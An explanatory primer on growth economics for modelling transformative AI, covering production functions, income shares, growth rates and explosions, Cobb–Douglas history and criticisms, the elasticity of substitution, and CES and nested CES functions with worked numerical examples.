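# Core economic concepts for modelling AI and growth: utility and production functions, the elasticity of substitution, and balanced growth

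## Output, inputs, income shares and growth rates

Growth theory is the branch of economics that studies why a country's output rises over time, how fast it can keep rising, and how the resulting income is divided between workers and owners of assets. Output usually means inflation-adjusted gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. The theory consists of small mathematical models. Economists studying how advanced artificial intelligence would affect an economy mostly take these existing models and change one or two parts.

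In a survey of that work, *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2020) ask how fast output grows in the long run, what happens to wages, and what fraction of output workers receive as wages (the labour share). The fraction that goes to the owners of capital is the capital share. Transformative AI is, loosely, AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. As output grows, wages might fall, rise more slowly than output, keep pace with it, or grow faster. If they rise more slowly, workers get richer while their share of output shrinks.

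Even doctoral students seem to need a refresher on the basic terms. In 2025, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's two-week summer course, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, drew mostly PhD economists. It began with a weekend on utility functions, production functions, substitution and the basics of growth before turning to AI.

### Production functions and utility functions

A production function is a rule giving the most output obtainable from given amounts of inputs. The usual version has two inputs: labour L, and capital K, the stock of machines, buildings, vehicles and computers that people have built and can go on using for years. With Y for output,

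Y = F(K, L).

In a toy economy, output is the square root of capital times labour, Y = √(K × L). With 25 machines and 100 workers, the economy produces √2500 = 50 units a year.

One more machine raises output to 50.99. The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, so the marginal product of capital here is about 1. (In calculus, it is the derivative of F with respect to K, here ½√(L/K), which is exactly 1.) If the same 100 workers already had 100 machines, one more would add only about 0.5. This pattern is called diminishing returns. The more of one input an economy has, with the other fixed, the less the next unit adds. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, observes that a third hammer is less useful than the first two as long as people have only two hands.

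The workers, meanwhile, have gained, because an extra worker adds 0.5 units of output with 100 machines, compared with 0.25 units with 25. Trammell and Korinek's survey assumes that, in production functions generally, each input becomes more productive at the margin as the other becomes more plentiful. This assumption matters because it means that adding machines raises what a worker can earn.

Diminishing returns apply when one input grows while the other stays fixed. If the toy economy doubles both inputs, to 50 machines and 200 workers, output also doubles, from 50 to 100. Economists call this constant returns to scale. They usually justify it with a replication argument. Trammell and Korinek remark that a second Earth, with all its labour and capital, would presumably produce as much as the first. But a second Earth would also double the land and minerals. Where these are scarce, doubling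 only the workers and machines would less than double output.

A utility function has the same form as a production function, but it relates goods to satisfaction instead of inputs to output, as in U = U(bread, films). The marginal utility of bread is the extra satisfaction from one more loaf, and it normally falls as the number of loaves rises. A consumer buys goods until the last pound spent on each yields the same extra satisfaction, just as a firm with a fixed budget hires inputs until the last pound spent on each yields the same extra output. Because the algebra is identical, a result about machines and workers often applies to food and entertainment once the variables are renamed.

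Utility functions differ from production functions in that utility has no natural unit, whereas output is measured in units such as tonnes or hours. Multiplying every value of a utility function by ten doesn't change a person's choices. The function's curvature starts to matter when the person chooses between consuming now and later, because it determines how much a richer future self would gain from one more loaf.

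### What inputs earn

In a competitive market, where many similar firms bid for the same workers, the wage settles at the marginal product of labour, which is 0.25 units of output in the toy economy. If firms paid 0.20, a rival could offer 0.22, hire more workers and still make 0.03 on each, so the bidding would continue until the wage reached 0.25. If the wage were 0.30, firms would lose 0.05 on the last worker hired, so they would cut back, and people without jobs would accept less. All hundred workers earn 0.25, even though production would collapse without them, because they are interchangeable and no firm has to pay any of them more than it pays the last one hired. By the same reasoning, each machine earns its owner a rent of 1.

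Add up the bill. The workers receive 100 × 0.25 = 25 and the machine owners 25 × 1 = 25, which comes to 50, the whole of output. This is no accident of the numbers. Enlarge any economy with constant returns by one percent, adding 0.01K machines and 0.01L workers. The new machines add 0.01K times the marginal product of capital, and the new workers add 0.01L times the marginal product of labour. Constant returns mean that these two additions together equal 0.01Y. Multiply through by a hundred:

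K × (marginal product of capital) + L × (marginal product of labour) = Y.

This result, known in mathematics as Euler's theorem, lets a growth model divide all income between workers and owners of capital. Without constant returns, paying each input its marginal product would not add up to total output. If output were K × L, for example, doubling both inputs would quadruple it. The marginal product of labour would be K and that of capital L, so the payments would total 2KL, twice what the economy produces. Economists ran into this problem when they tried to treat new technology as something firms pay for.

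The labour share is the wage bill divided by output, here 25/50, or one half. In the toy economy, the square-root formula keeps it at one half however many machines are added. With other formulas, the share rises or falls as capital accumulates, and much of the argument about AI is over which would happen.

In real markets, firms with market power can pay workers less than their marginal product and keep the difference as profit. Some people are also unemployed, whereas the simplest models assume that everyone has a job. Trammell and Korinek suggest interpreting a wage collapse in such models as a scenario in which many people do not work at all.

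### Growth rates

A few rules of arithmetic do most of the work in growth models. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add; when one divides another, the rates subtract. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, assume that without AI American GDP would grow by 2 percent a year and the labour force by 0.33 percent. Output per worker, the ratio of the two, then grows by 1.67 percent. (The rule is exact for continuously compounded rates and a close approximation for small annual ones.)

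Growth compounds because each year's percentage applies to a larger base, so small differences in the growth rate become large over time. A century at 2 percent a year multiplies output by about 7, and a century at 5 percent multiplies it by about 130. Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives roughly the number of years output takes to double, which is 35 at 2 percent and 14 at 5 percent. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, collect several forecasts of AI-driven growth, including 10 to 15 percent a year from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and 30 percent or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner. Output would double in about seven years at 10 percent and in under three at 30 percent. Moll and Imas think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, which would still at least halve the doubling time compared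 with 2 percent growth.

All of these paths are exponential, meaning that the growth rate and the doubling time stay constant. Two faster kinds of path appear in models of AI. In the first, the growth rate itself rises without limit. If it began at 2 percent and gained 0.1 percentage points each year, it would reach 7 percent after fifty years and 12 percent after a hundred. Output would become vast but would still be finite on any given date. Trammell and Korinek call this a Type I growth explosion, following Aghion, Jones and Jones in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*.

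A Type II explosion reaches infinity on a particular date. It happens, for instance, when the growth rate is proportional to the level of output, so that an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Starting from 2 percent, output after t years is

Y(t) = Y(0) / (1 − 0.02t),

and the denominator hits zero in year 50. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5, the third 6.25, and infinitely many doublings fit into half a century.

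Such a curve once fitted real data rather well. *Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) used 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. It assumed that people who can communicate cooperate better against nature when there are more of them, so a larger population grows faster. The best-fitting curve went to infinity late in 2026, give or take five and a half years, and its doubling time was always about half the time remaining. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) calculates that, by this formula, population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. In fact, the population growth rate peaked in the 1960s. The formula still tracked total population tolerably until about 1993, according to a historian interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). On that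 date, a little over 8 billion people were alive. The curve had fitted two thousand years of data well, but it failed once people chose to have fewer children and a larger population no longer meant faster growth.

The AI literature doesn't depend on infinite output being possible. Trammell and Korinek grant that physics rules out both infinite output and eternal exponential growth. But output could realistically resemble one of these explosions for a while, until land, energy or something else in short supply slows its growth.

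### From output to wages

The labour share is the wage times the number of workers, divided by output. Rearranged, that definition says

wage = labour share × output per worker.

The average wage equals output per worker times the labour share, which in the toy economy is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This is an identity, so it holds in any economy, competitive or not. By the rule for products, the wage's growth rate is the growth rate of output per worker plus the growth rate of the labour share, which is negative when the share shrinks. As Korinek and colleagues note, a model that fixes any two of these three quantities also fixes the third.

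A falling labour share therefore need not mean falling wages. The economist Alex Tabarrok gives a worked case: Tabarrok (2026), in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, supposes that without AI output per person grows by 2 percent a year and workers receive 60 percent of it. After ten years output is 1.22 times its starting level. If AI raises growth to 5 percent, it is 1.63 times, or about 34 percent more than on the path without AI. The labour share can then drop to 60/1.34, about 45 percent, before workers as a group earn less than they would have done without AI. Compared with the start of the decade they are 22 percent better off. The same sum for other growth rates gives:

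| Annual growth with AI | Years to double | Output after ten years, relative to 2% growth | Labour share that leaves total labour income unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.00 | 60% |
| 3% | 23 | 1.10 | 54% |
| 5% | 14 | 1.34 | 45% |
| 10% | 7 | 2.13 | 28% |
| 15% | 5 | 3.32 | 18% |

A collapsing labour share is dangerous for workers when growth stays ordinary. If the share fell to 45 percent and growth stayed at 2 percent, workers would be a quarter poorer than on the path without AI. In Tabarrok's "techno-optimist" case, the labour share is only 22.9 percent, but growth is 10 percent a year, so a transfer of 5.3 percent of GDP would make up the whole shortfall.

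The identity does not determine which row goes with which share. The same automation that raises output also moves income from workers to owners, and working out how much of one comes with how much of the other requires a model of production. Totals also leave out differences between workers. In the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP in 2030 is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI and the labour share is 45 percent. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, finds that total labour income in this scenario is almost exactly what it would be without AI. But wages in office, professional and managerial work are 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, while wages in all other occupations are 34 percent higher.

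### How AI enters the models

Most models have no separate variable for AI. An AI system is software running on chips, sometimes with a robot attached. People build and own chips and robots, so AI is usually counted as part of capital, K. Aghion and colleagues treat AI as the latest form of an automation that has been under way for at least two hundred years, from the spinning jenny through steam and electricity to computers. In Korinek and colleagues' model, automating a piece of work means that capital performs it instead of a worker. AI that helps workers do their jobs better enters differently, as a rise in the productivity of labour.

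Counting AI as part of K matters because an economy can turn its own output into more capital. Part of this year's production becomes next year's machines, which raise production again. But an economy does not gain workers just by becoming richer. As long as production needs both machines and workers, the scarcity of labour slows this process, because each new machine adds less than the last, as in the toy economy. If machines could also do the workers' part, including building machines, the scarcity of labour would no longer hold the process back.

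*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a later and more technical version of their survey, uses this idea to define transformative AI as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, which Karnofsky wrote in 2016 for a grant-making foundation, instead defines it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) define it as machines capable of virtually all economically valuable work. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, uses a numerical threshold, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports as growth in total factor productivity (TFP) of at least three to five times its historical average. TFP growth is the part of output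 growth that growth in the inputs does not explain. Korinek and colleagues put it at 1 percent a year without AI, so the threshold would be about 3 to 5 percent a year.

The same machine can meet one of these definitions and fail another. A robot that could do any job, but cost ten times a worker's wage, would meet the capability definition without changing growth. Software that made every worker far more productive might meet the productivity definition without replacing anyone. Trammell and Korinek's definition is the most useful for questions about growth and income shares because it specifies the mechanism. Since the Industrial Revolution, output per person in the leading economies has grown at a fairly steady rate and the labour share has stayed roughly constant. In this literature, transformative AI is AI that can replace labour closely enough to end one or both of those regularities.

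## Production functions and the elasticity of substitution, 1928 to 1961

Under the toy economy's square-root formula, workers receive half of output however many machines there are. Statistical work on whether real economies behave this way began in the spring of 1927, when the economist Paul Douglas was lecturing at Amherst College in Massachusetts. He had compiled figures on American manufacturing from 1899 to 1922: the number of workers, the stock of fixed capital and the volume of output. Douglas (1967), in *Comments on the Cobb-Douglas Production Function*, recalls plotting all three on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal percentage changes. The output line ran between the other two, a quarter to a third of the way up from labour to capital. Douglas took the chart to his friend Charles Cobb, a mathematician, and asked for a formula.

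### Cobb and Douglas's regression

In modern notation, Cobb's answer was

Y = M × K^a × L^(1−a),

where M is a constant for overall productivity and a is a number between 0 and 1. The toy economy is the case M = 1 and a = ½. Because the exponents add up to one, the formula has constant returns to scale built in.

Humphrey (1997), in *Algebraic Production Functions and Their Uses Before Cobb-Douglas*, credits J. H. von Thünen and Knut Wicksell with discovering the function long before Cobb and Douglas. Biddle (2012) points out that Cobb and Douglas's innovation was the use of regression, a statistical procedure that picks the exponents that fit the formula most closely to the data. Their regression gave labour an exponent of about 0.75, which left 0.25 for capital.

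*"A Theory of Production": The Estimation of the Cobb-Douglas Function* (Felipe and Adams, 2005) reprints the original figures, which show how well this works. The last column applies the exponents to the inputs, with M set to 1.

| Year | Labour | Capital | Output | Output by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1910 | 144 | 208 | 159 | 158 |
| 1920 | 193 | 407 | 231 | 233 |
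| 1921 | 147 | 417 | 179 | 191 |
| 1922 | 161 | 431 | 240 | 206 |

The formula fit output very closely for two decades, but it overestimated output in the slump of 1921 and underestimated it by a wide margin in the recovery. Douglas attributed such errors to his capital series, which counted all the machines that factories had, including those idle in a bad year.

In a competitive market, the exponents are also the shares of output that go to capital and labour. If labour rises by 1 percent and capital stays fixed, output rises by 0.75 percent. The 0.01L new workers together add 0.0075Y, so each adds 0.75Y/L. This is the marginal product of labour, which equals the wage in a competitive market. All L workers together therefore earn 0.75Y, and this share stays the same whatever the quantities of capital and labour. In calculus, the derivative of Y with respect to L is (1 − a)Y/L, and multiplying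 by L/Y gives labour's share, 1 − a. The same steps give capital a share of a.

The wage is therefore always the same fraction of output per worker, and the two grow at the same rate. Conversely, Vale (2024) shows in *A Note on the Cobb-Douglas Function* that if a cost-minimising firm with constant returns has the same labour share of cost in all circumstances, its production function must be Cobb–Douglas. So anyone who assumes that the labour share will stay fixed however much capital accumulates is implicitly assuming this function.

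Douglas checked the prediction against income data. Studies by the National Bureau of Economic Research put labour's share of value added (sales minus the cost of materials) in manufacturing at 74.1 percent for 1909 to 1919, close to the predicted 0.75. He took this as support for the theory that inputs earn their marginal products. Theorists resented the attempt to put numbers on an abstract theory, and statisticians doubted that such rough series had any meaning. Douglas remembered Ragnar Frisch and Horst Mendershausen saying that the study belonged in the waste basket.

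Douglas continued this work for twenty years, using individual industries as observations and adding data from Australia and New Zealand. At David Durand's suggestion, he stopped forcing the exponents to add up to one. With about 2,100 American observations and 1,400 foreign ones, the exponents were near 0.65 for labour and 0.35 for capital, and still summed to roughly one. By then the National Bureau had also lowered its estimate of labour's share to about 65 percent. The original labour exponent of 0.75 had always been somewhat fragile. Handsaker and Douglas (1937), in *The Theory of Marginal Productivity Tested by Data for Manufacturing*, note that exponents of two thirds and one third did better for the years before 1917.

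### Two objections to the aggregate function

The most awkward criticism of this work is that the exponents might have matched the income shares even if the theory were false. Henry Phelps Brown made the argument in 1957, and Anwar Shaikh and Paul Samuelson developed it in the 1970s. Felipe and Adams give it in a form that takes only a few lines. Value added all goes to somebody, so by the rules of bookkeeping

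Y = wL + rK,

where w is the average wage and r is the average profit on a unit of capital. By the rules for growth rates, the growth of output is then

(labour share × growth of w + capital share × growth of r) + labour share × growth of L + capital share × growth of K.

If the income shares happen to be constant and the term in brackets grows steadily, the expression becomes exactly the growth-rate form of a Cobb–Douglas function, with the shares as exponents and a steady trend in productivity. The derivation requires no assumptions about technology, competition or marginal products.

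Suppose, for example, that firms cannot substitute machines for workers at all, and that they set prices so that value added is always a third more than the wage bill. This pricing rule makes wages three quarters of value added. If average wages and profit rates also moved smoothly, a regression on these firms' data would return exponents of about 0.75 for labour and 0.25 for capital, and an economist might wrongly conclude that machines could replace workers fairly easily.

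Douglas defended his cross-industry studies by arguing that their errors made sense. Industries with some monopoly power produced more value than the formula implied, and those with desperately poor workforces produced less. But monopolists charge high prices whatever their technology, so this pattern does little to answer the objection. Samuelson thought the cross-industry results were tautological too, because capital's income was measured as what remained after wages. Robert Solow had also used an aggregate function in his 1957 study of American growth. He replied to Shaikh in 1974 that he had assumed that inputs earn their marginal products and had never offered the study as a test of that assumption. In *The aggregate production function*, Felipe and McCombie find this reply unconvincing and extend the criticism to the more flexible functions that came after Cobb–Douglas.

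Solow's reply seems fair, but it concedes the main point that a good fit is weak evidence about technology. The fit in the original data is also less good than it looks. When Felipe and Adams re-ran the regression without forcing the exponents to sum to one, they got 0.81 for labour and 0.23 for capital, close to the published result. When they added a steady trend for technical progress, capital's exponent became −0.53, which would mean that more capital reduced output, although the estimate was too imprecise to mean much. When they instead dropped two unusual years, 1921 and 1922, the exponents were 1.09 and 0.08, so the published result depends a good deal on those years. They attributed the poor results to wages and profit rates that did not grow steadily.

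The other objection is that K has no natural unit. Joan Robinson asked in 1953 what unit could measure "capital", given that it consists of lorries, looms and warehouses. The only common unit is money, and money values depend on the interest rate. A warehouse that earns 100 a year for ever is worth 2,000 when the interest rate is 5 percent and 1,000 when it is 10 percent. The same rise in the rate reduces the value of a machine that will earn 100 next year and then be scrapped only from about 95 to 91. A change in the interest rate can thus nearly halve the measured capital stock with no change in the physical goods. This makes the measure circular, because the return on capital is one of the things the production function is supposed to explain.

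Even with a perfect unit for capital, it would be hard to add up firms' production functions into a national one. An extra oven raises output by different amounts in a bakery and a hospital kitchen, so national output depends on who has the equipment as well as how much there is. Franklin Fisher, who studied the question for decades, concluded that the conditions for adding them up are so strict that no real economy is likely to meet them.

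Economists who use aggregate functions mostly accept all this. Solow wrote in 1957 that taking such a function seriously requires more than the usual suspension of disbelief. Solow (1967), in *Some Recent Developments in the Theory of Production*, treats aggregate inputs and outputs as statistical constructs, whose relationship has to be estimated by regression because no engineer can supply it. Economists usually defend simple models as useful for training intuition and producing numbers for policy. Felipe and Adams answer that the numbers are of no use if they only restate the accounts. This objection applies less to intuition, because a small model can still show which assumptions lead to falling wages. To reason this way, economists needed a way to describe technologies other than Cobb–Douglas.

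### The elasticity of substitution

In *Distribution and Economic Progress*, a chapter of his 1932 book *The Theory of Wages*, Hicks asked whether economic progress raises or lowers labour's share of national income. To answer this, he introduced the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution* credits Robinson with introducing it independently in 1933. Hicks later disowned his book, but Flatau (2020), in *Hicks's The Theory Of Wages*, thinks he judged it too harshly and counts the elasticity among the book's lasting contributions.

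An isoquant is a curve that joins all the combinations of inputs giving the same output. In the toy economy, 25 machines and 100 workers make 50 units, as do 50 machines and 50 workers, or 100 machines and 25 workers. The slope of the curve at any point is the number of machines needed to make up for the loss of one worker, which equals the marginal product of labour divided by that of capital. At these three points the slope is ¼, 1 and 4, so replacing a worker takes more machines as workers become scarcer.

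How fast the slope changes along the curve is its curvature, and this is what σ measures:

σ = (percentage change in K/L) ÷ (percentage change in the slope), for a small move along the isoquant.

In the toy economy, machines per worker and the slope both go from ¼ to 1 to 4, so σ is 1, as it is for every Cobb–Douglas function. If the isoquant bends sharply, a small change in the mix of inputs changes the slope a great deal, and σ is small. At the extreme, where σ = 0, the isoquant is L-shaped and the inputs are useful only in a fixed ratio, like the bicycle frames and wheels in Trammell and Korinek's example. A straight isoquant has an infinite σ, because the same number of machines replaces a worker no matter how many workers have already been replaced.

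Firms choose the mix of machines and workers at which the last pound spent on each adds the same output. At that mix, the slope of the isoquant equals the wage divided by the rent on a machine. So σ is also the percentage by which firms raise machines per worker when wages rise by 1 percent relative to rents. A 10 percent rise in relative wages leads firms to use about 5 percent more machines per worker if σ is 0.5, and about 20 percent more if σ is 2.

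From here the rule about income shares takes only a little arithmetic. Capital's income relative to labour's is

rK / wL = (r/w) × (K/L).

If capital becomes 1 percent more plentiful relative to labour, its relative price r/w has to fall by 1/σ percent for firms to employ all of it. Capital's income relative to labour's is its relative price times its relative quantity, so it changes by 1 − 1/σ percent. If σ is 0.5, the price falls by 2 percent and capital's relative income falls by 1 percent. If σ is 2, the price falls by half a percent and capital's relative income rises by half a percent. If σ is 1, the changes in price and quantity cancel and income shares stay the same, as in the Cobb–Douglas case. A more plentiful input therefore loses income share exactly when σ is below 1. De La Grandville and Solow (2016), in *Capital-labour substitution and economic growth*, call this the standard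 proposition and say it requires two inputs, constant returns and firms that minimise costs.

Economists call inputs gross complements when σ is below 1 and gross substitutes when σ is above 1. Even when machines and workers are gross substitutes, an extra machine still raises the marginal product of workers, as in the toy economy, and with it their wage, unless σ is infinite.

Hicks described σ = 1 as the case where more of one input raises the marginal product of the other in the same proportion as it raises total output. More generally, when capital grows and labour does not, the percentage rise in the wage equals the percentage rise in output divided by σ. For example, if capital earns a third of income and grows by 9 percent, output rises by about 3 percent. The wage then rises by about 6 percent if σ is 0.5, 3 percent if σ is 1, and 1.5 percent if σ is 2.

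The rule is symmetrical, because the elasticity of labour for capital equals the elasticity of capital for labour. Hicks used this to dismiss Hugh Dalton's claim that the share of property would rise whether work or property became more plentiful. If σ is above 1, a larger workforce raises labour's share just as a larger capital stock raises capital's.

He also tried the rule on history. He estimated that property received about 34 percent of the income produced within Britain in 1880 and about 31 percent in 1913. Capital had probably grown faster than the workforce, so σ must have been a little below 1. But property's share could hardly have been near a third in the Middle Ages, so σ must have been above 1 at some stage. Both inferences assume that inventions were neutral between capital and labour, since an invention that favours workers also raises their share.

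Hicks was not surprised that σ might change over time, because he understood national σ to cover more than the engineering of any one factory. When capital becomes cheap, consumers buy more capital-intensive goods, firms adopt known methods that were not profitable before, and inventors look for new ones. σ stays high while invention is active, but drifts down when invention dwindles and the best uses of extra capital run out. Hicks therefore expected labour's share to fall in the periods when wages grew fastest. He thought the only inventions that really threatened wages themselves were labour-saving methods that would have been profitable even at the old prices, had anyone known of them. He judged such inventions to be uncommon, and most dangerous when they entered a large industry that had long been conservative in its methods.

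### The CES function

For almost thirty years σ played little part in growth models. Most assumed either fixed proportions, where σ is 0, or Cobb–Douglas, where it is 1. In *Growth and the Elasticity of Factor Substitution*, first published in 1960, Pitchford (2004) objected that this limited what growth theory could conclude, and used a function that allowed other values. In 1961 Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Solow published *Capital-Labor Substitution and Economic Efficiency*, which made such functions popular. *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020), an archival history, presents the function as something several people discovered at about the same time.

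The 1961 paper started from a regularity in the data. It set the logarithm of value added per worker against the logarithm of the wage for the same industry in different countries. If firms could only use fixed proportions, a worker would produce the same amount whether wages were high or low, and the line through the points would be flat. Under Cobb–Douglas, the wage is a constant fraction of output per worker, so a 1 percent higher wage goes with 1 percent higher output per worker and the line has a slope of 1. Harcourt and Kerr report that the slopes were usually less than 1, so Cobb–Douglas did not fit. Fixed proportions, the other standard function, did not fit either, because wages and productivity were closely associated.

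Arrow and his co-authors then worked out which function would produce a constant slope between 0 and 1. With A for capital-augmenting technology (improvements that act like having more capital) and B for labour-augmenting technology, it is

Y = [a(AK)^ρ + (1 − a)(BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

This is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. The parameter ρ (rho) expresses σ on a different scale. It is negative when σ is below 1, zero when σ is 1, and positive when σ is above 1, up to a maximum of 1. The formula raises each of the two inputs to the power ρ, takes a weighted average of the results, and then raises that average to the power 1/ρ.

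Its marginal products are

marginal product of capital = a × A^ρ × (Y/K)^(1−ρ),

marginal product of labour = (1 − a) × B^ρ × (Y/L)^(1−ρ).

Dividing the second by the first gives the slope of the isoquant, which is proportional to (K/L)^(1−ρ). When machines per worker rise by 1 percent, the slope rises by 1 − ρ percent at every point on every isoquant. The elasticity of substitution is therefore constant at 1/(1 − ρ), which is the σ that went into the formula. The second line also explains the regression. Since 1 − ρ equals 1/σ, the wage is proportional to output per worker raised to the power 1/σ. Output per worker is therefore proportional to the wage raised to the power σ, which gives a straight line with slope σ on logarithmic scales.

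The regression assumes that an industry has the same production function everywhere. If rich countries are more efficient, they will have both higher wages and higher output per worker, and when the true σ is below 1 this pushes the measured slope up towards 1. The accounting objection also applies here. Nerlove's (1967) survey of attempts to measure σ, *Recent Empirical Studies of the CES and Related Production Functions*, already ran to some eighty pages, and economists still disagree about the value of σ.

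To get the income shares, multiply each marginal product by the quantity of its input and divide by output. Capital's share is

a × (AK/Y)^ρ,

and labour's is (1 − a) × (BL/Y)^ρ. When capital grows faster than output, AK/Y rises. Capital's share then falls if ρ is negative and rises if ρ is positive, which is the share rule once more.

The older functions are special or limiting cases of this one. When ρ = 1, output is aAK + (1 − a)BL, so either input can replace the other at a fixed rate. When ρ is close to 0, x^ρ is roughly 1 + ρ ln x for any positive x, so the bracket is roughly 1 + ρ[a ln(AK) + (1 − a) ln(BL)]. Raising this to the power 1/ρ and letting ρ approach 0 gives (AK)^a × (BL)^(1−a), which is Cobb–Douglas.

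At the other end, as σ approaches 0, ρ goes to minus infinity. If a = 0.5, AK = 1 and BL = 2, output is 1.07 when ρ = −10 and 1.007 when ρ = −100. A large negative power makes the smaller input dominate the average, so in the limit output equals the smaller of AK and BL, and the surplus of the other adds nothing to output.

### Ten times as much capital

The effect of σ on output and wages is easiest to see when capital grows and everything else is held fixed. In this example, a = 0.5, A = B = 1 and L = 1. When K is also 1, output is 1 whatever the value of σ, and each input earns 0.5. If K rises to 10 and σ = 0.5, then ρ is −1 and output is 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5) = 1.82. Capital's share is 0.5 × (10/1.82)^(−1), or 9 percent, and the single unit of labour earns the remaining 1.65. The other rows are calculated in the same way.

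| σ | Output | Capital's share | Wage | Rent on one unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any value, with K = 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5, with K = 10 | 1.82 | 9% | 1.65 | 0.02 |
| 1, with K = 10 | 3.16 | 50% | 1.58 | 0.16 |
| 2, with K = 10 | 4.33 | 76% | 1.04 | 0.33 |
| Infinite, with K = 10 | 5.50 | 91% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the first K = 10 row, capital is ten times as plentiful as before, but its owners' total income has fallen from 0.5 to 0.17. Labour is the scarce input and receives nearly all of the output, which is itself limited. Another tenfold increase in capital, to K = 100, would raise output only from 1.82 to 1.98, and no amount of capital can raise it past 2. Whenever σ is below 1, the capital term in the formula shrinks towards zero as K grows, and output approaches a ceiling set by labour alone.

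The ceiling also applies to better machines, because A multiplies K in the formula. Trammell and Korinek point out that if AI only made capital more productive, and σ stayed below 1, the labour share would rise towards 100 percent. For it to fall, as most people expect, AI would have to change something else in the production function, such as σ.

When σ is 1 or higher, output has no ceiling. Whether growth can then continue without new technology also depends on saving and on how fast capital wears out.

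Extra capital raises wages in every row of the table except the last, where capital and labour are perfect substitutes. Wages there stay the same because a worker is worth a fixed number of machines, however many machines there are. A fall in wages must have another cause, such as a new technology that changes the production function itself, which is what Hicks had in mind with his dangerous inventions.

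Workers are not always best off when machines are poor substitutes for them. In the table, the wage at K = 10 is highest with σ = 0.5, but at K = 100 it is 1.96 with σ = 0.5, 5.00 with σ = 1, and 2.75 with σ = 2. With σ = 0.5, workers receive nearly all of the output at K = 100, but the ceiling keeps that output small. With σ = 2, they receive less than a tenth of a much larger output and still earn more.

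### What the weight a means

The comparison in the table is fair only because all its economies start from the same place. Capital's share of income is a(AK/Y)^ρ, which equals a only if AK = Y or ρ = 0. In an economy with K = 4, L = 1, A = B = 1 and a = 0.5, capital's share is 20 percent if σ is 0.5. Changing σ to 2 while leaving a alone raises the share to 67 percent and output from 1.6 to 2.25, even though K and L have not changed. Changing the units in which capital is measured, such as counting machines in dozens, would also change the results.

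The remedy is to pick a baseline, normally the economy as it stands, and to measure everything relative to it:

Y/Y₀ = [a(K/K₀)^ρ + (1 − a)(L/L₀)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Now a is capital's share at the baseline, and changing σ changes the isoquant's curvature but not the baseline point or the slope there. This is called normalisation. Chilarescu (2025), in *Elasticity of substitution and general model of economic growth*, attributes the method to Olivier de La Grandville (1989) and to later work with Rainer Klump, which set out to compare economies that are identical except for σ. With the baseline fixed, a higher σ means higher output whichever way the inputs move. If K in the table fell from 1 to 0.1, output would drop to 0.18 with σ = 0.5 but only to 0.43 with σ = 2, because labour could more easily replace the lost capital.

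### More than two inputs

With several inputs, the simplest CES function gives every pair the same σ. That is implausible if a computer replaces a filing clerk more readily than it replaces an engineer. The usual solution is to nest one CES function inside another. The best-known example is *Capital-skill Complementarity and Inequality* (Krusell, Ohanian and colleagues, 2000), which uses nesting to explain why the American skill premium, the wage of skilled workers relative to unskilled ones, rose even though skilled workers became more plentiful.

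They divide capital into structures (N) and equipment (E), and labour into skilled (S) and unskilled (U). Equipment and skilled labour first combine into a bundle, the bundle combines with unskilled labour, and the result combines with structures:

X = [λE^p + (1 − λ)S^p]^(1/p),

V = [μU^q + (1 − μ)X^q]^(1/q),

Y = M × N^α × V^(1−α).

The weights λ and μ work like a in the simple function. The elasticity is 1/(1 − p) for the inner bundle and 1/(1 − q) for the next layer out. The outermost layer is Cobb–Douglas, so structures earn a constant share α. Krusell and colleagues estimated an elasticity of about 0.67 between equipment and skilled labour and about 1.67 between equipment and unskilled labour. With these elasticities, more equipment raises the marginal product of both kinds of worker, but raises it more for skilled workers. If λ is one half and E and S start out equal, doubling the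 equipment raises the skill premium by about 33 percent. Training more skilled workers lowers the premium, so its path depends on whether equipment or the supply of skilled workers grows faster.

In *Revisiting Capital-Skill Complementarity, Inequality, and Labor Share*, Ohanian, Orak and Shen (2021) calculate that the American stock of equipment, adjusted for quality, was more than eighty times as large in 2019 as in 1963, while the stock of structures was less than five times as large. Krusell and colleagues found that changes in the measured quantities of inputs could account for most of the movement in the skill premium over thirty years, without an unexplained trend in favour of skill.

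The reliability of this result depends on how equipment is measured, so Robinson's question about units applies here too. A later sensitivity analysis, also called *Capital-skill complementarity and inequality*, shows that with other reasonable measures of capital, the same model predicts skill premia that bear little resemblance to the actual ones. The finding that equipment complements skilled labour more than unskilled labour is more robust than the model's fit. Valdes-Bobes (2025), in *Industry Workforce Heterogeneity and Wage Inequality*, estimated the model separately for 53 American industries from 1988 to 2018 and found this pattern in 44 of them, though the elasticities varied widely.

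Using data to 2019, Ohanian and colleagues find that the model still tracks the skill premium closely but does less well on the split of income between labour and capital. With the original estimates, the model predicts that the large increase in equipment would raise labour's share of income substantially after 1992, much as in the σ = 0.5 row of the table, but labour's share of gross income fell. They get closer to the data by re-estimating the elasticity between equipment and skilled labour, which rises from 0.67 to 0.76, but the model still puts labour's share 2 to 4 percentage points too high in the final years.

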